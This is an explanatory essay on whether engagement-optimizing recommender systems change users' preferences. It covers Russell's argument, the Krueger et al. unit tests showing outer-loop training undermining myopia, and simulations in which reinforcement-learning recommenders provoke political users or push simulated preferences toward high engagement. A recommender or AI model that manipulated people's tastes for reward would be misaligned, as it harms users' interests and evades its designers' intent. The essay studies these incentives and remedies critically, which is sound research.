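# Do Recommender Systems Reshape Users' Preferences to Make Them Easier to Satisfy?

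## What exactly is the claim?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond. These systems fill the front pages of YouTube and Netflix and the feeds of TikTok, Facebook and X. Amazon ran the first widely known one in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social platforms mostly didn't adopt them until the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

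Companies train recommender systems to get clicks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that these systems succeed partly by changing their users, who become easier to predict and so easier to satisfy.

### How a recommender works

X is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its For You timeline. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release from the finished timeline back to its sources. When a user opens the app, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from accounts the user doesn't follow. Machine-learning models then predict how the user would respond to each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, are unsafe or that the user has already seen, and a last stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

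The prediction step does most of the work. In the version that X (2026) describes, a model takes in the user's past likes, replies and shares and outputs fifteen probabilities for each candidate, among them the chance that the user will like the post, reply to it, linger on it or block its author. A weighted sum turns these into one number:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The ranking depends heavily on the size of the weights, but the release that Bekavac and Mayer audited omits them. They cite an older documentation file, from 2023, in which a reply has 27 times the weight of a like. With that ratio, a post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.077. A post with a 3% chance of a like and a 0.4% chance of a reply scores 0.03 + 27 × 0.004 = 0.138, so it ranks higher even though readers are less likely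 to like it.

LinkedIn works in much the same way. *Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta et al., 2026) describes an early-stage model that scores tens of thousands of candidates per request. Each score is a weighted sum of three predictions (a click, a long read, and a like, comment or share), and the weights are adjustable.

Software predicts how a user will respond to a recommendation mostly from how other people have behaved. Narayanan summarises the usual method as asking how similar users engaged with similar posts. The predictions draw on a large record of past behaviour. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years adds their responses to more than half a million videos. The company retrains the model as new responses join the record. This cycle, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains the next recommendations, is called a feedback loop. In *From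 "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) prefer this term to the better-known ones in their title, which researchers define differently in almost every paper.

### Engagement, preference and the time horizon

Engagement means measured responses such as clicks, plays, watch time and likes. A company would rather maximize revenue or loyalty, but nobody can measure how much showing one post at one moment adds to either, so it uses engagement, which it can record immediately. YouTube optimized for clicks until 2012, but this led to a flood of clickbait thumbnails, so it switched to expected watch time.

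A preference is what a person is disposed to choose or value. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so they have to be inferred from what people choose or report. Engagement is unreliable evidence of them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, note that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms, and blame the assumption that what people do shows what they want. *Recommended Selves* (2026) takes the same point from the economist Amartya Sen: a person may watch a video only because it caught the eye, without preferring that sort of video, and the behavioural record looks the same either way. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a randomized experiment on Twitter in which users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking picked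 for them.

For a recommender system, a satisfied user is one who responds to its recommendations, so a person could become much "easier to satisfy" in this sense without becoming any happier.

Recommender systems also differ in the time horizon over which they optimize engagement. A myopic system chooses each recommendation for the immediate response alone, while a long-horizon system chooses recommendations for total engagement over many future steps, usually by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and shifts towards those that brought more reward. Suppose a user clicks on football clips 10% of the time and would click on a certain chess clip only 8% of the time, but seeing the chess clip would raise the chance of a click on every later item to 12%. A myopic system would show football. Over ten recommendations, football yields 10 × 0.10 = 1 expected click, while the chess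 clip and nine later items yield 0.08 + 9 × 0.12 = 1.16. A long-horizon system that had learned these numbers would therefore show the chess clip first.

X's weighted sum covers only responses to the post being scored, so it appears myopic. Some newer designs have broader objectives. *TGR* (2026) describes a recommender that can generate the whole list at once and aims to optimize feedback on the list, including how long the user stays in the app. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a model to choose a sequence of items for long-term satisfaction. It also describes obstacles to deploying reinforcement learning in recommenders, including sparse feedback and uncertainty about what the reward should be.

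### Russell's argument

The best-known statement of the claim is in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell writes that the solution for a system built to maximize clicks "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to look for items the user already likes. The system can then show users items they will probably click on, which brings in revenue. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click. If both premises hold, software with no political aims pushes people towards the extremes. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of NATO among the consequences.

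Later versions are more guarded. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Russell tied the claim to mathematical models and conceded that outsiders do not know what the algorithms are doing to society, because the companies keep the data. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that theory and simulations "suggest" the effect, citing *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote. He appealed to common sense for the premise about extreme views and offered no measurement. In a later statement to the Senate, however, he widened the charge, saying that recommenders gradually modify personalities as well as preferences.

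The target has also changed, from a more predictable user in 2019 to a user more susceptible to clicking in 2022. These can differ, since somebody who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the platform. Predictability, meaning how accurately a system can forecast a user's responses, benefits the platform only when it helps the system find something the user will click on. Suppose a user wants politics on half of all days and cooking on the other half, with no outward sign of which day it is. The best single recommendation earns a click half the time. If the same user came to want politics every day, recommending politics would earn a click every time. Current engagement rates leave plenty of room for gains of this kind. By Narayanan's figures, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 in 100 of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little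 over 5 in 100.

The premise about extremism is detachable. If it is false, a recommender might still make people more predictable, perhaps by making them blander.

### Four links

Russell's argument is a chain, and it holds only if each of these statements is true:

1. Recommendations change people's preferences.
2. The changed preferences are easier to satisfy, in the sense that they yield more engagement.
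3. The system makes the change because it raises engagement.
4. The effect is large enough to matter.

To test whether recommendations change preferences, a researcher would give randomly chosen groups different recommendations for a while, then offer everyone the same options and compare what they pick or how they rate them. A correlation between recommendations and preferences isn't enough, because people who get jazz recommendations usually loved jazz already.

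Preferences can change without becoming easier to satisfy, so this part of the claim needs its own evidence. That evidence would be higher engagement, or more accurate forecasts, when the same system recommends the same candidate items to users whose preferences have changed. Forecasts also improve when a user's preferences stay the same, because the platform has more data about the user after three years than after three days.

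The claim that a recommender system changes users' preferences *because* doing so raises engagement is about how the system is trained, so observing users cannot settle it. A researcher needs to know what the company trains the system to maximize and over what time horizon. Ideally, the researcher would also remove the reward the system gets from changed preferences and see whether its recommendations change.

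Measuring the size of the effect requires long experiments on real platforms. The most useful kind is a holdback experiment, in which a random group of users keeps an older algorithm while the rest receive the updates. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell argues that the effect is large because hundreds of small nudges a day add up. They may, but they may also fade overnight or cancel one another. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) raised early doubts about the size of the effect, answering *Human Compatible* with studies in which YouTube's algorithm did not tend to radicalize viewers. It also noted reports that an older version of the algorithm had been much worse.

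Harm is still possible if one step in the argument fails. Recommendations could change people's tastes a great deal even if the system had no incentive to change them, and the lack of an incentive would not make those people any better off. The incentive could also exist but be too weak to notice in present systems.

### Exposure, choice, belief and preference

In April 2021, Zach Freitas-Groff quoted Russell's passage in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021), and asked for evidence, especially empirical evidence. Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but was surprised by the claim that this was already happening. Part of the doubt was about what counts as a change in preference. A video site that introduces someone to a new channel may get many more clicks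 from that person, but perhaps only because the person now knows the channel exists. Russell seemed to be making a stronger claim, that people come to want different things even when their surroundings and information stay the same.

A recommender can change what a user sees, chooses, believes or prefers. Suppose a man watches football clips, and one week the app starts filling a fifth of his feed with chess. His exposure has changed, whether or not he watches any of it. Soon he is playing several chess clips a night. His choices have changed too, though perhaps only because there is more chess to choose from, and he might return to football if he got his old feed back. Then he learns from a clip that some chess games last three minutes and end in a scramble against the clock, and he starts looking for chess even on the old feed. He always liked fast contests, so the change is in his belief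 about where to find them. His preference has changed only if he comes to care about chess in a way he did not before, so that he would now pick it over football when, given the same options and information, he once would not have.

Platform data record exposure and choice well but the other two hardly at all, so when a man switches from watching football to watching chess, it is easy to conclude too quickly that his tastes have changed.

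Some cases are hard to classify. Russell says in the World Economic Forum interview that he does not know whether he would like durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. If he tried one and then bought it every week, he might have acquired the taste or discovered that he had it all along. In the forum thread, Ozzie Gooen raised a similar question about whether groups that divide over abortion differ in their preferences or in their information, and he thought the distinction was thin. It is thin in places, but a test that holds the menu of options and information fixed can still distinguish someone who has only seen more chess from someone who has come to love it.

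### The by-product explanation

A commenter, reallyeli, offered Freitas-Groff an alternative to Russell's account. In this account, people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows them more of it. If this makes them more extreme and they click on even more of it, the cycle reinforces itself. But the change in users is a by-product, because the system would have made the same recommendations if nobody had changed. Freitas-Groff agreed that this explanation was simpler and could not work out why Russell thought it was wrong.

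Another commenter, nora, defended Russell, arguing that the pressure he describes is strong if human preferences are malleable in this way and the algorithms are strong enough to detect it, and thought both conditions probably hold. Flodorner added that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications, so some planning ahead had already been tried, though it was unclear whether a myopic method would have worked as well.

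Freitas-Groff's own objection was about the size of the effect. To change someone's preferences much, a system has to recommend many videos over a long period, and each one may or may not get a click. Freitas-Groff expected the gains from those clicks to be much larger than any later gains from having changed the viewer, and expected noise to hide what remained. Nobody in the thread had numbers. The chess clip from the earlier example suggests the objection is weaker than it sounds for a system with a long horizon. Showing the clip lowers the click probability by two percentage points once, and a lasting rise from 10% to 10.3% would more than make up for that over the next nine items. A rise that small can't be detected in one person's clicks. A platform with millions of users can average out much of the noise, but it still has to connect the later clicks with the earlier clip.

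Reallyeli had contrasted the by-product story with an algorithm that radicalizes people "intentionally", and SamClarke asked in the thread what it could mean for a current machine-learning model to intend anything. Training selects the model that does best on its objective. If changing users is a good strategy for doing well, training will favour a model that changes users, whether or not the model intends anything. Reallyeli then dropped the word and asked whether the best explanation of why training selected this model involves the change in users. Reallyeli guessed that training would select the same model even if extreme content did not make anyone's views more predictable, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

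SamClarke is right that Russell's argument doesn't require intention, and why the software changed a person's tastes makes little difference to that person. But the explanation matters for predicting or preventing the next case. If the change is a by-product, planning further ahead gives a system no added incentive to produce it, and the remedy is to change what the company counts as engagement. If the change itself increases the system's reward, longer horizons and stronger optimizers should produce more of it, including changes that reduce clicks at first. Russell closes the passage in *Human Compatible* by asking the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do, and that extrapolation depends on the system actually having an incentive to change preferences.

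Reallyeli also sketched an experiment that could distinguish the two explanations, but didn't know whether it was practical. The algorithm would choose between an item that users are likely to click and one that they are less likely to click but that makes those who do more polarized. If it reliably picked the polarizing item, it would be giving up immediate clicks, so the item's current popularity could not explain the choice.

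## When does it pay a recommender to change its users?

Reallyeli's experiment tests for a system that gives up clicks now to get more later. An example with two recommendations shows which few numbers determine whether that trade is worthwhile.

### A trade over two visits

Suppose a user opens an app twice, and each time the app recommends one item, on either topic A or topic B. The user clicks on A with probability 0.4 and on B with probability 0.3. Seeing B once, however, raises the probability of a click on B to 0.7. The app has four possible plans:

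| First visit | Second visit | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| A | B | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| B | A | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| B | B | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 |

A myopic system recommends A on the first visit, because 0.4 is higher than 0.3, and A again on the second, because nothing has changed. A system that maximizes total clicks recommends B twice. It loses 0.1 of a click on the first visit and gains 0.3 on the second.

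Many systems count later clicks, but for less than immediate ones. If a click on the second visit has weight w, then showing A twice is worth 0.4 + 0.4w and showing B twice is worth 0.3 + 0.7w, so B is better when w is greater than 1/3. The weight can be a discount that engineers choose or the chance that the user comes back. If only a quarter of users return, changing their tastes by showing B yields fewer expected clicks than showing A, even if the system values all clicks equally. With ten later visits instead of one, B is better if each has a weight of just over 1/30.

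A recommender gains from changing a user only if the change does better than the best alternative. If seeing B had raised B's probability only to 0.4, the user would have changed but the system would have gained nothing, because A's probability was already 0.4. Carroll and colleagues suggest that some preferences might bring in more engagement than others because the platform may have more content that matches them, or because people who strongly like one kind of content may engage more than people who are lukewarm.

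A recommender has more reason to change its users' tastes if users leave when they don't click. A commenter on *counterfactual control incentives*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, imagined a site that suggests up to five posts in a row and loses the user at the first one they don't click. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who does will click on every panda post after that. Suggesting only cat posts yields about 0.97 expected clicks, while suggesting only panda posts yields 2.

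### The same change by accident

Now suppose B starts at 0.45 instead of 0.3. A myopic system recommends B because it is the better choice today, and the user still ends up at 0.7. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a myopic recommender also moved users in the same direction as a long-horizon one, though less far.

Here the change in the user is a by-product, since the myopic system would recommend B at a click probability of 0.45 even if seeing B had no effect on the user. Without that effect, the long-horizon system in the original example would switch to A, because showing B twice would yield only 0.6 clicks.

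*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence what they predict, distinguishes learning from steering. A recommender learns when it gets better at serving users as they are, and steers when it changes them in ways that let it score higher. In the original example, switching from always recommending A to always recommending B looks like a mistake for users as they are, because B scores only 0.3 with them. But the switch also changes the users, which adds 0.4 and brings the score to 0.7.

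A company that only retrains its model on the latest data may never find this out. As long as it recommends A, A gets 0.4 in its data and an occasional first showing of B gets 0.3, so A looks best. If it had started with B, B would get 0.7 and look best. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model stable if it is optimal for the data that its own use produces. Recommending A and recommending B are both stable here, though recommending B gets 75% more clicks per visit.

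### Changing the users or changing the audience

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call these changes auto-induced distributional shift, meaning changes that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it receives. Such shift isn't always bad. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions should make collisions rarer.

For a recommender, the shift takes two forms. It can change who uses the service, as when a news outlet's inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. It can also change what a given user is interested in. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a fake news story makes people more inclined to believe it, but they only presume that it also makes them more interested in such stories. Their definition covers any change in how a given user responds, so it doesn't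 distinguish someone who learns that chess can be fast from someone who comes to love chess.

A recommender can get many more likes by changing which users stay, without changing anyone's preferences. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two categories of content. The first type likes category 1 with probability 0.95, and the second type likes it with probability 0.1. Both types like category 2 about 80% of the time. Users leave the first time they dislike something. A myopic system recommends category 2, because it is the most likely to get an immediate like, and receives about 4 likes per user before they leave. The best long-run policy is to recommend category 1 every time. This drives away 90% of the second type on the first recommendation, but the first type stays so long that the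 average is 9.55 likes per user.

After two recommendations, about 99% of the remaining users are the first type. The average user on the site is now much easier to satisfy, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A rise in engagement per active user is therefore poor evidence for Russell's claim unless the researcher tracks the same people, including those who leave.

### Present, revealed and pursued

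An incentive can exist without affecting what a system does. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. They call it *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it does behave that way.

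In the two-visit example, the recommender has an incentive to recommend B whenever its performance is measured by clicks over both visits. Myopic training hides this incentive because each update depends only on whether the user clicked on the latest recommendation. Long-horizon training reveals it, but the system may still not act on it, perhaps because it has too little data to connect the second click with the first recommendation.

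This makes it hard to interpret a recommender that leaves its users unchanged. Its training may hide the incentive to change them, or may reveal an incentive that is too difficult to exploit. In the second case, a stronger model trained the same way could start to change people. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. They call them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on individual pieces of code.

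The first is a prediction task. On each round the learner guesses two random numbers, and its penalty is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now and reduces the next round's expected penalty by the other number's variance. Over many rounds, this lowers the total penalty if that variance is greater than 0.25. A myopic learner should keep guessing zero.

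The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by 1/2 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next, whatever the agent did last time. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating here is like recommending B, and it gives a higher weighted total reward if the next round has a weight above 1/2. The name "cooperating" is misleading, because an agent that is supposed to be myopic passes the test by defecting.

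### How an outer loop reveals the incentive

Learners with ordinary myopic training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a standard method for tuning machine-learning models. It trains many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners' own objective stayed the same, but large populations often failed both tests.

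This happens because the two loops compare different things. The inner loop compares defecting with cooperating within a round, where defecting always earns more. The outer loop compares learners. One that has been cooperating earns 0 and one that has been defecting earns −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. It doesn't have to forecast anything, because the cooperator's current reward already includes the benefit of its previous move.

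A defector can still do well for one round. Suppose five learners all cooperate, and then one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. On the next round, the original defector earns −1/2 and comes last. The copy also earns 1/2 for one round and then −1/2, while the remaining cooperators still earn 0.

Larger populations failed more often, as Krueger and colleagues had expected, because they are more likely to contain an unusual learner that happens to cooperate. Shorter intervals also increased the failure rate, since they give the outer loop more chances to copy such a learner.

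Failures occurred even when the outer loop acted after every round, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspected that correlation also contributed, since a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago. To isolate the time horizon, they used an outer loop that maximized total reward over several rounds. It produced cooperation, but the same loop with one-round intervals did not. To isolate correlation, they used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. Because the agent usually repeats its last move, its estimate for cooperating comes mostly from rounds worth 0, and its estimate for defecting comes mostly from rounds worth −1/2. In 10 of 30 runs the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. However, the researchers had contrived the starting conditions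 by giving it an artificial memory of defecting with a bad result, and without such a start it always learned to defect.

A recommender could make the same mistake. Suppose a myopic system in the two-visit example estimates a single click rate for B from all past data, without recording who has seen B before. If half of the past recommendations of B went to users who had already seen it, the estimate is 50%, higher than A's 40%. The system then recommends B to newcomers, who click only 30% of the time, which creates more of the repeat viewers who keep the estimate high. It would fail reallyeli's test by giving up immediate clicks, even though it doesn't plan ahead.

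So myopia is harder to guarantee than it seems. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses myopic training to stop AI agents from learning harmful multi-step plans. This worked in the paper's three test environments, but such plans could reappear when the feedback depended on what actually happened after an action.

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. Because cooperating now raises a rival's score, the outer loop no longer favours it. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. In the worst remaining case, a population of ten with an outer-loop step after every round, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

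### A toy news recommender

The same researchers then built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. Each recommendation increases that user type's interest in the kind of article at the top. It also changes how often users of that type come back, depending on how much they like the article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

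The experiment compared 20 learners with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. It ran 20 trials, using the same random seeds for both versions. With copying, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests moved further overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

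The simulation tests whether the outer loop increases the drift. It is not evidence that real readers change in this way, because Krueger and colleagues wrote the drift into the environment. A faster learner might cause more drift simply because it is further along, so they also compared copying with ordinary training at equal accuracy. Copying came with more drift above about 60% accuracy and less below it. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

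That comparison is weaker evidence than the unit tests. Drift makes users easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of drift, and comparing recommenders at equal accuracy doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the incentive. Unlike the unit tests, the news environment also doesn't force a choice between accuracy now and accuracy later. The pattern also depends on the settings. It held when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the audience changed faster than individual interests.

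Context swapping failed here. With copying, it made no clear difference to how fast or how far users drifted, and without copying, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuited to this environment because the simulated populations diverge, so the best recommendations for one are no longer the best for another. Real groups of users also differ, so this failure is more relevant to actual platforms than the success in the unit tests.

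### Outer loops on real platforms

Companies also run an outer loop whenever they test several versions of a recommender and keep the one that does best. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that repeated retraining and tuning could favour long-term manipulative strategies in this way, even if each model optimizes only short-term metrics.

YouTube has automated much of this process. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an inner loop that trains a video-ranking model by reinforcement learning on behaviour within a session. In the outer loop, agents built on Google's Gemini models propose changes, including new definitions of the reward, and test the best ones on live traffic. The agents select changes that improve business metrics that can take days or weeks to respond. Engineers supply the initial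 idea and review the results. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with about ten at most under the manual process. One new reward, which added a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with content, raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several other systems that improve recommenders in a similar closed loop.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether any of the gains came from changes in users' preferences. Their outer loop is also less direct than population-based training, because it chooses a design and trains a model from it, while population-based training copies the weights that produced the high score. A live test can reward a version for changing its users only if the same people stay with that version long enough for their new tastes to affect its results. A two-week test, for example, does not count clicks in the third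 month. If users switched between versions on every visit, the test would work much like context swapping.

The incentive also depends on how much influence the company has over its users. *Performative Power* (2022) argues that a firm with great power can steer users towards behaviour it prefers, instead of taking their current behaviour as given. Competition can weaken the incentive in two ways. A service with fewer users and strong rivals has less influence, and users who develop a taste on one app may satisfy it on another, which then gets the clicks.

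Whether a real platform benefits from changing its users therefore depends on quantities that no toy model can provide, especially how much a recommendation changes later responses and how long the change lasts. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured." *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can influence events and still be valid, so a platform can't measure this influence by checking its forecasts against its results. In the two-visit example, a forecast of 0.7 for B is exactly right for everyone who has already seen B. To discover that the figure was 0.3 before they saw it, the company would need a group of users to whom it had never recommended B.

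## What happens in simulations that reward long-run engagement?

In a simulation, researchers write the rules that determine what users prefer, so they don't have to infer it. They can decide how easily users' tastes change, reward a recommender for total clicks, and watch what it learns to do. Two studies have done this for recommender systems, and since 2024 researchers have run similar experiments on chatbots.

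### Drawing the incentive

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, begin with a causal influence diagram, a chart of what affects what in a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, circles for features of the world that can vary, and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means one thing affects another. A dashed arrow into a square means the decision-maker has that information when it decides.

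In the simplest diagram of a recommender, the system recommends an item based on the record of a user's clicks and receives a reward if the updated record contains a new click. This diagram omits the user's interests, which also affect what the user clicks. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a circle for the user's hidden interests, with an arrow to the next record of clicks. They also add an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read may change what interests them.

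The second arrow opens a new route to reward:

recommendation → later interests → later clicks → reward

An *instrumental control incentive*, a term from the AI researcher Tom Everitt and colleagues, exists on anything through which a system's decisions could affect its reward. If a particular change to that thing would increase the expected reward, the system also has an *instrumental goal* to bring the change about. In the earlier example with two visits, the system has a control incentive on the user's interests whatever the numbers are, but it has an instrumental goal to change them only if doing so earns it extra clicks.

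A diagram with no such route would rule out the incentive, but a diagram can't show how large the incentive is, because its arrows don't specify the size of each effect.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* for a reinforcement-learning recommender if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at some point. They say a recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on interests.

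The second definition turns reallyeli's question into a precise one about whether the change in users explains why training produced this behaviour. But it also covers some innocent cases. Suppose a myopic system in the two-visit example happens to show topic B first. This makes the user keener on B, so the system shows B again. If seeing B had no effect on the user, the system would go back to topic A. Its behaviour therefore meets the definition, even though it never gave up a click and only responded to a change that had already happened. Reallyeli's experiment is a stricter test because it is designed to detect a system that gives up clicks to cause the change.

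Kasirzadeh and Evans class user tampering as *transition tampering*, after the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. They do so because the recommender changes how likely users are to click, and users are part of its environment. The reward for a click stays at one point. In reward-function tampering, an agent instead alters how its reward function values outcomes, so that the same outcome earns more.

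Several proposed remedies for reward tampering work only if the hidden quantity they protect has no effect on what the agent observes next. Recommenders can't meet this condition, because a user's interests affect every click, and the system has to observe that effect to learn what to recommend. One remedy that could still work in principle is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original interests predicts, instead of for actual clicks. But someone who took up politics independently of the recommender would then keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

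### A recommender that provokes its users

To see whether a learner would exploit such an opening, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a service that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There are five types of user, with these initial click probabilities:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
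| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Each time a simulated left-wing user gets a right-wing post, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Left-wing posts have the same effect on right-wing users' probability of clicking on right-wing posts. The centrist's probabilities don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarized. They capped the probabilities at 0.75 because a user who clicked on every post from one side would be implausible.

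The recommender used Q-learning and weighted later clicks almost as heavily as immediate ones. Its only inputs were the number of posts it had shown from each source and the number the user had clicked on, so it had no direct access to anyone's politics.

With left-wing users, the system settled on a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and their responses showed which type of user they were. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely click on. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which they by then clicked on much more often. It used the same strategy with right-wing users, but with left and right swapped. It showed mostly centrist posts to the centrist user, whom it could not change.

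Over a long session, provoking a user can increase total clicks even if it hardens the user only slightly. Suppose the system has already identified a user as strongly left-wing. Thirty left-wing posts yield 30 × 0.4 = 12 expected clicks. If the first post is right-wing instead, and multiplies the later click probability by g, the total is 0.1 + 29 × 0.4 × g. This exceeds 12 when g is above about 1.026, so the provocation needs to raise the later click probability by only about 3%. In a session of ten recommendations, it would need to raise it by more than 8%.

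Recommending right-wing posts in the second quarter passes the stricter test, because the system loses immediate clicks by doing so and only the effect on later clicks can explain it. The strategy also appeared when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the system, and when they tested it on four types of user that were not included in training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the results with a simple recommender that picks at random for the first ten posts, then sticks with whichever source has the best click rate. It earned similar total rewards. They find this more worrying, because the learner kept learning to provoke users even though other policies earned about as much. One could equally conclude that deliberate provocation adds little reward. The comparison can't show which reading is right, because the simple recommender also provokes people: a left-wing user gets about three right-wing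 posts during its random phase. A better comparison would be a recommender that never shows users posts from the opposing side.

### Users who are most engaged when they are predictable

The simulation by Carroll and colleagues, which Russell cited to the US Senate, is closer to his original claim. It represents each user's preference and each item of content as a direction on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as their preference, 0 if it is at right angles to it, and −1 if it points the opposite way. Engagement is the total value of the items the user picks.

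At each step the recommender offers a mix of items, and the user picks one according to a choice model:

P(item) ∝ (item's share of the mix) × e^(β × item's value)

β measures how consistently the user picks what suits them. If half of the mix matches the user's preference and half is at right angles to it, a user with a β of 1 picks a matching item 73% of the time, and a user with a β of 4 does so 98% of the time. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's preference. It peaks at 1 for preferences at 80° and at 4 for preferences at 270°, so users with preferences near 270° are the most predictable and yield the most engagement.

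The simulated users' preferences then change by a rule adapted from an economic model in which people partly choose what to like. Users expect future feeds to resemble the current one, with the most common items making up even more of it. They shift towards preferences that would let them enjoy such a feed, while also giving weight to their current preferences. A recommender can therefore shift users' preferences by filling their feeds with a particular kind of content.

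All users started with preferences near 130°. The long-horizon recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, drove them into the high-engagement region, moving them further than the myopic one did. Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender by the preferences that users had at the time, but also by the preferences they had started with:

| Recommender | Engagement | Same picks, judged by initial preferences | Same picks, judged by "natural" preferences |
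|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning raised simulated users' engagement by 31%. But judging by their initial preferences, the users would have been indifferent, on average, to what they ended up choosing. A company that measured only engagement would count this as an improvement.

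### Natural preference shifts and the penalty

People's tastes also change without a recommender, so how far someone's preferences have moved from where they started is a poor measure of harm. Carroll and colleagues wanted to know how preferences would develop if users could see all available content and choose freely. Nobody can collect such data, so they used a recommender that offers a random selection instead. They call the changes that occur under this recommender *natural preference shifts*. In their simulation, natural shifts moved most users towards the lower peak at 80°, while reinforcement learning moved them towards 270°.

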